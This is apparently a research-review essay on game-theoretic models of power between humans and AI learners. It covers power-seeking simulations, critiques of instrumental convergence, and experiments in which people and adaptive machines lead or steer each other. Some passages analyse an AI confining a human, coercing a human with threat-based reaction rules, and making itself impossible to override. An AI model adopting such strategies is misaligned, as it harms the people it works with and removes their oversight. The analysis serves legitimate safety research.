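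The human loses power here because she can't predict the AI, not because it is working against her. Its goal is unrelated to hers, so she would average the same 0.62 against an AI that chose its move by coin toss. In the short-sighted maze, nine tenths of POWER comes from the next step, so this effect probably accounts for much of the −0.54. In the corridor, by contrast, the AI gains by limiting what the human can do.

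The illustration also helps to explain Harris and Suo's finding that, when the agents can overlap, the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. They attribute this to the human's fixed policy, which the AI can exploit almost perfectly from any position. In the one-step example, the AI knows where the human will go next and chooses accordingly. The opposition is therefore very lopsided, since the human would benefit from having the AI in a corner but the AI would gain little from cornering the human.

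The correlation also doesn't measure how much is at stake. In the short-sighted maze without the no-overlap rule, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in the corridor cell and 0.653 when it is at the junction, a difference of 4 percent. If all the differences in her POWER were a hundred times smaller, the correlation would be the same. The correlation also gives every joint state equal weight, including those that the trained agents seldom visit. A positive correlation would not rule out conflict. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends who play the building game Minecraft together. Each may benefit from the other's success overall, but only one can mine a particular block of gold.

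Neither agent in the simulations pursues POWER. Each AI policy maximises one particular reward function, and Harris and Suo calculate POWER afterwards by averaging over many such functions. The human could not act on the results, because she learned her policy before the trained AI existed. She never tries to keep the AI in a corner, although she would gain from doing so. The model therefore leaves out the human's attempts to get the better of the AI, which a contest would normally include.

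The threshold of 0.2 also needs care, because Harris and Suo say it depends strongly on how the goals are mixed. They produce a goal correlation of 0.2 by giving the AI exactly the human's goal in a fifth of the draws and an unrelated goal in the rest. Each state's POWER is then a weighted average of its values in those two extreme cases, and those values determine the crossing point. A developer who tried and partly failed to give an AI human goals might instead produce an AI that always shares most of the human's goals but misjudges a few. The threshold for such an AI could be higher or lower.

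They also warn against using any correlation between goals to measure alignment in practice. An AI might agree with people about every state of the world except its favourite, which people consider a disaster. The correlation would be high, but an AI good at reaching its favourite state would cause the disaster.

The model assumes that the human never learns that the AI exists, and this assumption matters most for the balance of power. A reader asked Harris and Suo whether two agents with identical goals might still fight if neither could be sure what the other would do and each began to stockpile resources as a precaution. They replied that the model is of little use for answering this, because the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy and the human never considers the AI at all, so neither has any reason for suspicion. They also accept that the setting is a useful model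 of the long run, when AIs may learn vastly faster than people, but not really of the period before that.

Harris and Suo report, from early tests whose data they did not publish, that a human who learned alongside an AI with a predictable routine was usually easier to exploit than one who learned alongside a random AI. This suggests that the AI a human trains against also affects how easily the human can be exploited after they stop learning. A natural next experiment is to train the human against a range of purposeful AIs before fixing the human's policy.

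Harris originally described the findings as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, but by the last post, Harris and Suo were more cautious. They had shown only a handful of the hundreds of simulations they ran, all with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards tend to be sparser and more extreme. They called their conclusions anecdotal and the results existence proofs, and added that it would be good news if instrumental misalignment by default turned out to be fragile. The cautious description is better. The simulations show that opposed valuations can arise from unrelated goals, and the corridor shows a way for an AI to benefit from restricting a human, but they don't show how often either would happen with human opponents who respond.

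### Thorstad's case against power-seeking arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the inference from "power is useful" to "AIs will take it". In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he criticizes theorems about single agents, such as those of Turner and colleagues, and how others use them. Several of his objections also apply to Harris and Suo's work.

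Thorstad separates three claims that are often treated as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue power. The third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Warnings about catastrophe depend on the third claim, but arguments for instrumental convergence often establish only the first. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A POWER correlation bears on the first claim, because it describes which situations would be useful. An agent that cared about several things might not pursue a situation even if it would be useful.

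Another objection is that the argument relies on counting states. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state and the alternatives are many. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One response is that developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Another is that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and give them similar values. Thorstad has more sympathy for the second response, but it means that the number of states is no longer much help in predicting what an agent will do.

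An agent acts on the values it has, so most rearrangements of those values may be irrelevant. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime as a result. This objection applies to Harris and Suo, whose averages treat every assignment of rewards to states as equally likely, although training is supposed to make some assignments far more likely than others.

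Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that they need a separate argument to show that this is hard. As counter-evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is reasonable evidence that the model can recognise a misguided instruction, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI would do over a long task in which restricting people happened to be useful.

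*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the claim that power is a convergent aim is partly true in an important way, and tries to state that truth without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. But it also proves that power cannot rank every pair of options. In many situations no suitable notion of power favours one choice over another, so the tendency to seek power does not help predict what an agent will do. This thesis is more modest than the one Thorstad attacks, and the paper explicitly does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

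Harris and Suo's corridor example partly answers one of Thorstad's objections, that Turner and colleagues prove something about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that it leads to harm for others. In the corridor, the AI gains by confining the human, so its advantage comes from the harm itself. The example still doesn't show how far an AI would go, and it depends on a human who cannot adapt. Thorstad also objects that power-seeking theorems assume an AI wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Harris and Suo's model adds a foolish human, who keeps acting as if a superior opponent were part of the environment.

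### Other measures of human power

More recent work measures people's loss of power in ways that avoid some of these problems. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) place a user, an AI assistant that helps the user, and a bystander on a grid. They measure empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens later. An agent whose choices all lead to the same result has no empowerment. They count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random.

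This comparison provides a baseline that the POWER correlation lacks. The human in the one-step example would lose nothing if the same test were applied to rewards, because she earns 0.62 against both the trained AI and the random one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, by contrast, found that the trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the grids they generated, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. These findings suggest that disempowerment is not a fixed consequence of the environment or of a gap in ability.

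The user and the bystander follow fixed policies, and only the assistant learns. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues say that real people might adapt to repeated disempowerment, but defend the simplification as a way to show that the problem arises even in the most straightforward setting. The three-room example is a reason for caution about this defence, because fixing a person's policy can also make the harm larger. A loss that appears in the simple setting could therefore shrink in a more realistic one.

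*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) comes closer to filling the gap. Its measure, like POWER, is based on the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, but it also accounts for what people know about the AI's actions and how they expect others to behave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) is an attempt to connect such measures with empowerment. Under a measure that includes people's knowledge, a human who expects the AI to close a door can have more power than one who doesn't, even if both face the same three rooms.

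## How a slower learner can lead a faster one

The human in Harris and Suo's simulations never responds to the AI, but a human who keeps learning, even very slowly, can influence a much faster opponent. Since the AI always moves to its best response, the human's policy determines the AI's, and the human can look for the policy that produces the most favourable response. This is why the anticipating human in the quantity game settles at 6 units, while the myopic human settles at 4.

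### Relative speed and the order of play

Zrnic and colleagues study an organisation that runs a predictive model (the decision-maker) and the people the model judges (the agents). They divide time into epochs. The slower side makes one update at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then makes a fixed number of updates before the next epoch. They call a decision-maker reactive if it updates more often than the agents and proactive if it updates less often.

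This difference changes what is rational for the agents. Suppose spammers rewrite their messages once a week. If the filter will stay the same for months, they should aim to get past it. If its owner keeps retraining it, the week's clicks depend mostly on how the filter changes in response to the new messages. Messages that all get through on Monday morning are then a poor choice if they lead to a much stricter filter by the afternoon.

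By the main theorem, the slower side leads in both cases. Learning converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads if the decision-maker is proactive, and to the one in which the agents lead if it is reactive. The result holds in the limit as the number of epochs and the faster side's updates per epoch both grow.

The theorem doesn't contradict the case of the myopic human, who gains no lasting advantage from being slow, because it assumes more about the slow side. Zrnic and colleagues take the agents to be no-regret learners, whose average result ends up no worse than that of the best single action in hindsight. When the decision-maker is reactive, this comparison includes how it would have responded to that action. A myopic human in the quantity game fails this test, because selling 4 units earns 16 a round when selling 6 throughout would have earned about 18.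 Zrnic and colleagues also show that the slow side's results approach those of a leader's action whether or not it behaves rationally. A large gap in speed therefore puts the slower player in the leader's position, but the player still has to learn to use that position.

A slower learner can lead without any insight into its opponent. In the setting Zrnic and colleagues analyse, neither side knows the other's payoffs. A proactive decision-maker makes a small random change to its model, waits while the agents adapt, measures how well the changed model performs and uses the result to choose its next change. Because the agents have already adapted, the measurement includes their response. A slow player can thus, in effect, anticipate that response by waiting before it judges a choice.

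This method's bound on the decision-maker's average excess loss shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs. A finite speed gap is enough to keep this rate if the agents improve by gradient steps and continue each time from where they left off, because they then need only a constant number of updates per epoch.

Zrnic and colleagues cite a real example from research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson on ride-share drivers. The platform's algorithm raises fares when drivers are scarce, so drivers occasionally arrange to log off together, wait for fares to surge and then log back on. The tactic works even though the drivers are slower than the algorithm, because it relies on the algorithm responding quickly. If the algorithm took a week to react, the drivers would lose a week's income while they waited. They have to coordinate because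 a single driver who logs off barely changes the supply.

### When both sides prefer the slower side to lead

Zrnic and colleagues give examples in which both sides gain when the slower side leads. The easiest to calculate uses linear regression, which predicts a quantity by multiplying each known value by a weight and adding the results.

Suppose a lender predicts how reliably applicants will repay from a single score. Without manipulation, the right weight on the score is 1, meaning an extra point of score goes with an extra point of reliability. The scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and every applicant can inflate their score by up to 2 points.

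If the lender leads, it has to expect the full 2 points of inflation at any positive weight, so its best choice is a weight of 0.2, which raises each applicant's prediction by 0.4. If the applicants lead, they know that the lender will respond to inflation of *μ* points with a weight of 1/(1 + *μ*²). Their gain is then *μ*/(1 + *μ*²), which peaks at 0.5 when they inflate by 1 point. Inflating further would reduce their gain because the lender would lower the weight. At 1 point of inflation, the lender uses a weight of 0.5, and its loss beyond unavoidable noise falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

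Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In their version, only people whose true answer is no can alter their data. For any original data, neither side does worse when the people lead, and in some cases both do strictly better. In simulations with a manipulation limit of 2, the benefit was clear when 10 or 50 percent of people had a true answer of yes. The order of play did not affect the final outcome when 90 percent did, or when the limit was 1.

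These results treat the agents as a single player. An individual applicant has almost no effect on the lender's weight and would gain by inflating the score by the full 2 points, so the applicants can lead only if they can restrain one another. The drivers face the same difficulty.

### Three games

When both players compete by choosing quantities, a human who anticipates the AI's response can sell 6 units, knowing that the AI will respond by selling 3. The price is then 3, so the human earns 18 and the AI earns 9, compared with 16 each in the Nash equilibrium.

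Being slow helps the human keep this advantage. If the AI stayed at 3 units, the human could earn 20.25 by cutting back to 4.5. But the AI would then raise its output to 3.75, reducing the human's profit to 16.88, and further adjustments would bring both players back to 4 units. A human who could change output as quickly as the AI would constantly be tempted to cut back. But if the human sets output once a month and the AI adjusts within the hour, the human would earn at the 20.25 level for only an hour before dropping to 16.88 for the rest of the month.

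A fixed human who learned alone in this market would also sell 6 units, since *h* × (12 − *h*) peaks there. The quantities match by coincidence, because the AI's best response always halves the price the human would get alone. This halves the human's profit at every quantity and leaves the peak in the same place. The AI responds optimally to a human who never adapts, yet it earns half as much as the human, which shows that a best response to an opponent may not be enough to beat that opponent.

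The fixed human's success depends on how they learned. Harris and Suo's human trains alongside an AI that acts at random. If that AI sold between 5 and 7 units, with an average of 6, the human would learn to sell 3. The trained AI would then sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25, while the human would earn 13.5.

Now suppose that the players set prices instead of quantities. Each sells 12 − 2*p* + *q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the other player's, and production again costs nothing. A player's best response to *q* is to charge (12 + *q*)/4. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

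A human who leads knows that the AI will respond to a price of *p* with a price of 3 + *p*/4. The human therefore sells 15 − 1.75*p* units, and the human's profit peaks at a price of about 4.29. The AI charges slightly less, about 4.07, and sells more. The human earns 32.14 and the AI earns 33.15. Both have gained, but the human would have gained more as the follower.

In matching pennies, the human shows heads or tails, the AI tries to match it, and the loser pays the winner one coin. A human who always shows heads, or who follows any other pattern that the AI has learned, loses every round. A human who shows heads at random 60 percent of the time loses 0.2 coins a round on average, because the AI can always show heads. At exactly 50 percent, the average loss is zero however fast the AI learns, because knowing the odds doesn't help it guess.

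Even odds are not enough if the order is predictable, as when a player alternates heads and tails. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, mice played matching pennies against a computer that used the full history of choices and rewards to predict and counter their next choice. Against an opponent that doesn't learn, randomness is unnecessary. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites a study of macaques whose computer opponent played the equilibrium odds. The macaques ended up making the same choice more than 90 percent of the time, which did not lower their expected reward.

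Randomising at the right odds makes the AI's speed irrelevant, but people may find those odds hard to play. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, humans playing the Inspection game, a two-choice contest, differed from the equilibrium frequencies by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.02 for chimpanzees. In matching pennies, a player with an error of 0.13 would show one side 63 percent of the time and lose an average of 0.26 coins a round to an AI that had learned those odds.

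| Game | Each player in the Nash equilibrium | Leading human | Following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Prices | 32 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Matching pennies, with randomising | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three games, the leading human does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium. This is true of any game in which the AI has a single best response to each human policy. The human can always choose their Nash policy, and the AI will respond with its own, so the human's best policy can't do worse than that. In matching pennies, the AI has many best responses to even odds, but they all leave the human with an average of zero. The human must be able to commit to odds instead of a single action in that game, or the AI will win every time.

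In the quantity game, the human gains at the AI's expense by making it sell less. Both gain in the price game, because the human leads the AI to charge more and the AI benefits from the human's higher price.

An AI that can choose its speed may refuse to follow, because it can slow down even though the human can't speed up. In the quantity game, it could hold its output at 6 units until the human had adapted, and earn 18 instead of 9. In the price game, it would do better to keep responding quickly. Zrnic and colleagues let their decision-maker choose its speed, and assume that it can work out how often the agents adapt by monitoring its data for changes. A human's lead is therefore most secure when the AI also prefers the human to lead, or when something such as a learning rule fixed by its developers forces the AI to keep responding.

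### People against an adaptive machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested whether people take the lead when a machine responds quickly. Their study, *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. In the first of three experiments, 20 people recruited online moved a cursor from side to side with a mouse or touchscreen. The cursor's position, from −1 to 1, was the human's action, *h*. A bar on the screen showed the human's current cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. The machine's action, *m*, which the participants couldn't see, also affected the bar.

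The players had these cost functions, where lower values are better:

human's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

For any *h*, the machine's cost is lowest when *m* = *h*, so its best response is to copy the human. The human's best response to a given *m* is *m*/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only when *h* and *m* are −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. A human who leads can replace *m* with *h* in the first formula, because the machine will copy, and this reduces the formula to (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125. This is lowest at *h* = 0.2, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium has both players at 0.2.

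| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.02 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.02 |

Leading cuts the human's cost by 44 percent and leaves the machine's unchanged.

The machine used gradient descent to lower its cost step by step. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven adaptation rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The rate is the fraction of the gap to its best response that the machine closes in each step. If it took one step for each of the 60 measurements per second, it would need almost four seconds to halve the gap at a rate of 0.003, but about a tenth of a second at 0.1. Each person played two 40-second trials at every rate, in random order. The controls were mirrored in some trials so that participants couldn't memorise a good position.

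As the machine learned faster, the participants' typical actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At the slowest rate, these actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg values but not from the Nash values, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. The same shift occurred with cost functions of a different shape.

At the slow end of this range, a rate of 0, the machine doesn't learn at all. Chasnov and colleagues fixed its action at −0.2, to which the human's best response is also −0.2, so a person who does the task well will end up at the Nash equilibrium. That condition shows that people can find a best response to a stationary opponent, but not what happens when both players learn. The results at faster rates are more informative because they rule out one account of how the participants learned. If people had followed the myopic gradient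 rule, they would have stayed at the Nash equilibrium at every positive rate, as they would in the quantity game.

The participants apparently led the machine without knowing it was there. They didn't see its action and didn't need to think about its goals. A fast machine responded to each cursor movement before they judged the result, so the bar showed the combined effect of both changes. Trial and error therefore let them account for the machine's response without predicting it, as it does for Zrnic and colleagues' slow decision-maker.

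*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested this more directly by changing what people could see. It used five adaptation rates and tested 30 people in each version of the game. In the main version, each player's action was two numbers. Some participants saw only a circle whose size showed their current cost. Others saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, showing the cost of each nearby position if the AI's action stayed the same.

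With the circle, play again shifted from Nash to Stackelberg. The overall trend was similar with the grid, but participants' actions were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium. The grid's extra information was accurate at each moment but misleading as a guide to action, because it showed the myopic calculation. At a moderate adaptation rate, costs rose for the participants who had it. Isa and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the grid when the AI was slow enough for the grid's predictions to come true, and paid more attention to their current cost when the AI was fast.

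Comparing the two displays is complicated because the version with the circle took 60 measurements a second, while the one with the grid took 24. If the AI took one step per measurement, as the published algorithm implies, it was also two and a half times slower for participants who saw the grid. The slower speed alone could have moved the results at intermediate rates towards the Nash equilibrium.

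Isa and colleagues' simulations support the explanation based on trial and error. Their simulated person considers a small step in each of two opposite directions, lets the AI make ten adjustments in response to each, and then moves in the direction with the lower cost. If the AI is slow, ten adjustments hardly change its action, so the comparison measures only the direct effect of the step and the person settles near the Nash equilibrium. If the AI is fast, the same comparison includes most of its response and the person settles near the Stackelberg equilibrium.

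The AI did best at a moderate speed. With the circle display, its cost fell almost to zero at a rate of 0.01 and was higher at slower and faster rates. Isa and colleagues had placed the AI's ideal outcome halfway between the two equilibria, so the result is partly due to the design. It still shows that a player can do worse by adapting faster. The AI in both studies also responded very simply. In the other two experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine adjusted its rule for responding to the human, which changed who benefited.

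### What a player can secure against a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines what a player can guarantee against any opponent that has the no-regret property, whether or not it learns by gradient descent. The player, here the human, knows the game and can plan ahead, while the opponent, here the AI, only learns from experience over many rounds.

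The paper's central theorem is that the human can get an average payoff as close as desired to the human-led Stackelberg payoff, provided the game lasts long enough. The only condition on the game is that the AI has no redundant action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

The quantity game shows how the proof works. Suppose the human sells 6 units every round and the AI can sell any whole number of units. The AI's best response is 3 units, which earns 9. Selling 2 or 4 units would earn 8, so the AI earns at least 1 less in any round when it doesn't sell 3. If its learning method guarantees that it will finish 10,000 rounds no more than 200 behind what the best single action would have earned, it can depart from 3 units in at most 200 of those rounds, or 2 percent. If this limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for many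 learning methods, the maximum share drops to 0.2 percent over a million rounds. Whenever the AI sells 3 units, the human earns 18. In games where the AI's best response only ties with another action, Deng and colleagues alter the leader's odds slightly to make the desired response strictly better.

The theorem requires the human to keep a steady policy and know enough about the AI's payoffs to calculate the equilibrium, but it doesn't require the human to learn slowly. The participants who watched a bar or a circle lacked that knowledge and had to use trial and error.

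In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, the human's long-run average can't exceed the Stackelberg payoff, which in these games equals the Nash payoff. In matching pennies against a no-regret AI, for example, the human can secure an average of about zero but no more. By planning ahead, the human can avoid being exploited but can't profit from the AI's learning.

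The same limit applies in any game if the AI has only two actions, or if it meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. An AI meets this standard if it would have gained almost nothing on average by consistently replacing one of its actions with another, such as choosing right every time it had chosen left.

Without these restrictions, the human can sometimes do better than a Stackelberg leader. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is at or close to the highest. Several widely used learning methods belong to this group. In the example, the human chooses between two actions, top and bottom, and the AI chooses between left, middle and right:

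| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | human 0, AI slightly above 0 | human −2, AI −1 | human −2, AI 0 |
| Bottom | human 0, AI −1 | human −2, AI 1 | human 2, AI 0 |

The human's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The human would like to play bottom while the AI plays right, but the AI's best response to bottom is middle. The human can get around this by playing top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. During the first half, the AI learns to play left, while middle builds up a large hypothetical loss. After the switch, left soon loses its small lead. Middle is now the best response, but it takes almost the whole second half to make up its earlier losses. Until then, right has the highest total, so the AI plays it and the human earns 2 a round. The human averages about 1 a round over the whole game.

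This extra gain depends on the AI being slow to discount its past experience. An AI that learned fast enough to respond to the human's current policy would switch to middle almost immediately, and the human would then get −2 a round.

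## When the faster learner also predicts how the human will respond

A human who leads in the quantity game relies on the AI to pick its most profitable quantity each time the human moves. An AI that can predict the human's behaviour can do better by choosing a reaction rule, a policy that makes its own quantity depend on the human's.

Suppose the AI sells 5.5 units if the human sells 0.5, and otherwise sells enough to drive the price to zero. The human earns nothing at any quantity except 0.5, where the price is 6, the human earns 3 and the AI earns 33. The human's best response is to sell 0.5 units, although a human who led against a simpler AI would have earned 18.

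Game theorists call this outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The AI moves after the human in every round but is still the leader, because it chose its rule first and the human adapts to that rule.

A human who learns by trial and error might never find the half unit, since every other quantity earns zero and gives no hint of which way to move. A smoother rule solves this problem for the AI. If it sells 11 units for every unit the human sells, the price is 12 − 12*h* and the human's profit is:

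12 × *h* × (1 − *h*)

The human's profit rises to a peak of 3 at half a unit and then falls, so a human who keeps moving in the direction that raises profit will end up there. Both players sell at the same price, so the AI earns 11 times as much as the human throughout.

The multiple determines how the players share the market. If the AI sells *k* units for each of the human's, the human does best by selling 6/(1 + *k*) units, and the two always earn 36 between them. A multiple of 2 gives the human 12 and the AI 24, while a multiple of 1 gives them 18 each. A reaction rule can support a fair bargain as well as an unfair one. The even split was unstable when both players chose quantities, but now the human gains nothing by selling more, because the AI will match the increase.

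### Why the human might refuse

Carrying out the threat earns the AI nothing. If the human sells 6 units regardless, the AI has to sell 6 as well to bring the price to zero, and it gives up the 9 it could have earned by selling 3. In a game played once, a human who expects the AI to do whatever earns it the most at that moment can ignore the threat.

If the game repeats, the two may end up in a standoff in which both earn zero. In each round of standoff, the human forgoes the 3 they could get by giving in, and the AI forgoes 9. If the AI gives in first, the human gets 18 a round instead of 3, a gain of 15. If the human gives in first, the AI gets 33 instead of 9, a gain of 24. One round of winning makes up for five rounds of standoff for the human but fewer than three for the AI, so the human has good reason to hold out.

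An AI that demands less is harder to resist. With a multiple of 2, the human gives up 12 a round by refusing, for the chance to gain 6. The AI can also make its threat credible by making itself unable to back down, for example by running a program that nobody can override. This works only if the human can verify the commitment or learns of it from experience.

The AI's speed makes the rule easier to enforce. If the human sets output once a month and the AI reacts within the hour, a human who defies the rule earns well for at most an hour and then faces a price of zero for the rest of the month. Each month's income already includes the punishment, so the human doesn't have to believe any announcement.

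Speed is less useful when the AI is searching for a good rule. It can try several multiples and keep the one that earns it most, without knowing the human's profits. But its earnings under a new multiple are a poor guide until the human has adapted. So although the AI reacts quickly, it must revise its rule slowly, holding each one steady while the human catches up, like the slow decision-maker that Zrnic and colleagues describe. It can avoid this wait only by practising on a simulated human.

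### Two machines that chose rules

Chasnov and colleagues' second and third experiments each had 20 new participants, who again moved a cursor to keep their cost bar small. The machine now followed a linear reaction rule that set its hidden action, *m*, according to the cursor position, *h*. It kept to one rule for each 20-second trial and revised it after every pair of trials, ten times in all. Both experiments began near the outcome in which the human leads and the machine copies.

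In the second experiment, the machine tried to predict how the person would respond to its actions. The two rules in each pair differed only by a constant, which shifted the machine's action slightly. The machine compared the person's typical positions in the two trials and estimated how far the person moved for each unit that it moved. In theory, this estimate is −0.2 at the starting point, so the person moves 0.2 units left if the machine moves one unit right. The machine then adopted the multiple of *h* that would minimize its cost if this estimate stayed true. With an estimate of −0.2, the multiple rises from 1 to about 1.17.

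The predicting machine did worse than the copying one, and the human did better. Play shifted towards a point where each player correctly expects how the other will respond and does its best given that expectation. The shift was statistically clear in the players' policies but not in their positions.

The machine's estimates of how the person responded to its actions were close to the theoretical values. Its problem was that it had not worked out how the person would respond to a new rule. Each time the machine changed its multiple, the person's policy changed too. In theory, the person's response ends up at about −0.54 instead of −0.2.

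In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its rule without modelling the person. The rules in each pair of trials had slightly different multiples. The machine compared its costs in the two trials to estimate the slope of its cost, then moved the multiple in the direction that reduced it. People had time to adapt to each rule, so the comparison included their response to it. Play moved towards the machine's ideal outcome, in which both actions are zero.

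| Theoretical outcome | *h* | *m* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human leads (start of both experiments) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| End of the second experiment | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| End of the third experiment | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The cost functions explain why people ended up near the machine's optimum while still responding optimally. When both actions are close to zero, each unit the human moves the cursor right raises the human's cost by 2/15, and each unit the machine moves right lowers it by 22/75. If the machine moves 5/11 as far as the human, it lowers the human's cost by 5/11 × 22/75 = 2/15 for each unit the human moves, which cancels the increase. The human then gains nothing by moving either way. When the machine copied the cursor fully, its effect was larger, so moving right lowered the human's total cost.

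By the last pair of trials, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, although the slope of its rule still fell short of the theoretical value. In theory, the human's cost is 20 percent higher than when the human leads but still a third lower than in the Nash equilibrium (0.144), so the machine's steering removes only part of what the human gained from its responsiveness.

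A participant who understood the machine's method could have pushed the rule back up by making the machine's cost rise whenever it tried a lower multiple, though this would have made the bar larger for a while. Participants had little reason to try, because they received a flat $2 and were told to keep the bar small.

Chasnov and colleagues note that people could counter the machine by reasoning about its choice of rule, and the machine could then reason about that, and so on without end. They did not observe this regress and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may have prevented it.

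Other evidence suggests that people do take at least one step of this kind. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, had 64 people play a competitive game in pairs, repeatedly choosing between two actions. The model that best fitted most players was one in which players consider how their own past choices are changing the opponent's behaviour. Simpler models fitted nearly a third of the players better.

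Another 76 people then played 100 rounds against each of two programs. One program responded to a tally of the person's choices, and the other also estimated how its own past choices had affected the person. The game was fair in equilibrium but favoured one role in practice. Players in that role should choose the action with their largest prize most often, while players in the other role should choose theirs least often.

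People in the favoured role won fewer points against the more sophisticated program, which used an extra step of prediction, while people in the other role did no worse. Griessinger and colleagues set the programs' learning parameters to the average values they had found in people, so this is the effect of deeper prediction without faster learning.

### What makes a learner steerable

Steering a learner means choosing actions for their effect on what it learns. In Deng and colleagues' example, the human steers the learner by playing top first and then switching to bottom, and earns more than the leader's payoff. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) traces the learner's vulnerability to steering to its memory of earlier rounds.

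They also prove that if a learning method can miss out on a total of *R* by not swapping actions (its swap regret), there is a game in which a steerer earns *R*/2 more than a leader would. For example, a swap regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds allows an extra 500. Low swap regret was already known to be sufficient to hold the steerer to roughly the leader's payoff, and this proof shows that it is also necessary. However, the game in the proof is tailored to the learner's weakness, so a learner may still be safe in the games it actually plays.

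Private information makes protection harder. A buyer may know how much an item is worth on each occasion when the seller doesn't. The buyer might then run a separate low-swap-regret method for each possible value, but Mansour and colleagues give an example in which a steerer can still beat the leader's payoff by a wide margin.

Learning speed affects the loss in two opposite ways. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies zero-sum games against a standard method that favours actions in proportion to how well they would have done so far, with a learning rate, *η*, setting how strongly. In an idealised version where the learner adjusts continuously, the steerer's best plan is to keep the same policy throughout. The extra gain over the whole game is at most ln(*m*)/*η*, where *m* is the learner's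 number of actions. A faster learner loses less because it corrects its early mistakes sooner. With ten actions, the maximum extra gain is about 230 at a rate of 0.01 and 23 at a rate of 0.1.

When play takes place in separate rounds, fast learning creates a new weakness. Suppose an AI that uses this method is trying to match a human's coin in matching pennies, and the human simply alternates between heads and tails. After a round of heads, an AI with a learning rate of 0.1 shows heads 55 percent of the time, just as the human switches to tails. That round of tails evens out the AI's totals, and the cycle repeats. The human wins an average of about 0.05 coins a round. At a rate of 0.5, the AI shows heads 73 percent of the time after a round of heads, and the human wins about 0.23 coins a round. Because this AI only keeps totals, it misses the alternation that an AI looking for patterns would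 notice at once, and learning faster increases its losses. It can keep both kinds of loss to a small share of the total by using a lower rate in longer games.

Assos and colleagues assume that the steerer knows both the learner's payoffs and its learning method. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a steerer that knows only its own payoffs and that the learner has no regret in the long run. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the steerer does, in one of these games some no-regret learner will keep the steerer's payoff below the leader's payoff by a fixed amount per round. The learner can hide its payoffs by making a few poor choices, which the no-regret guarantee allows.

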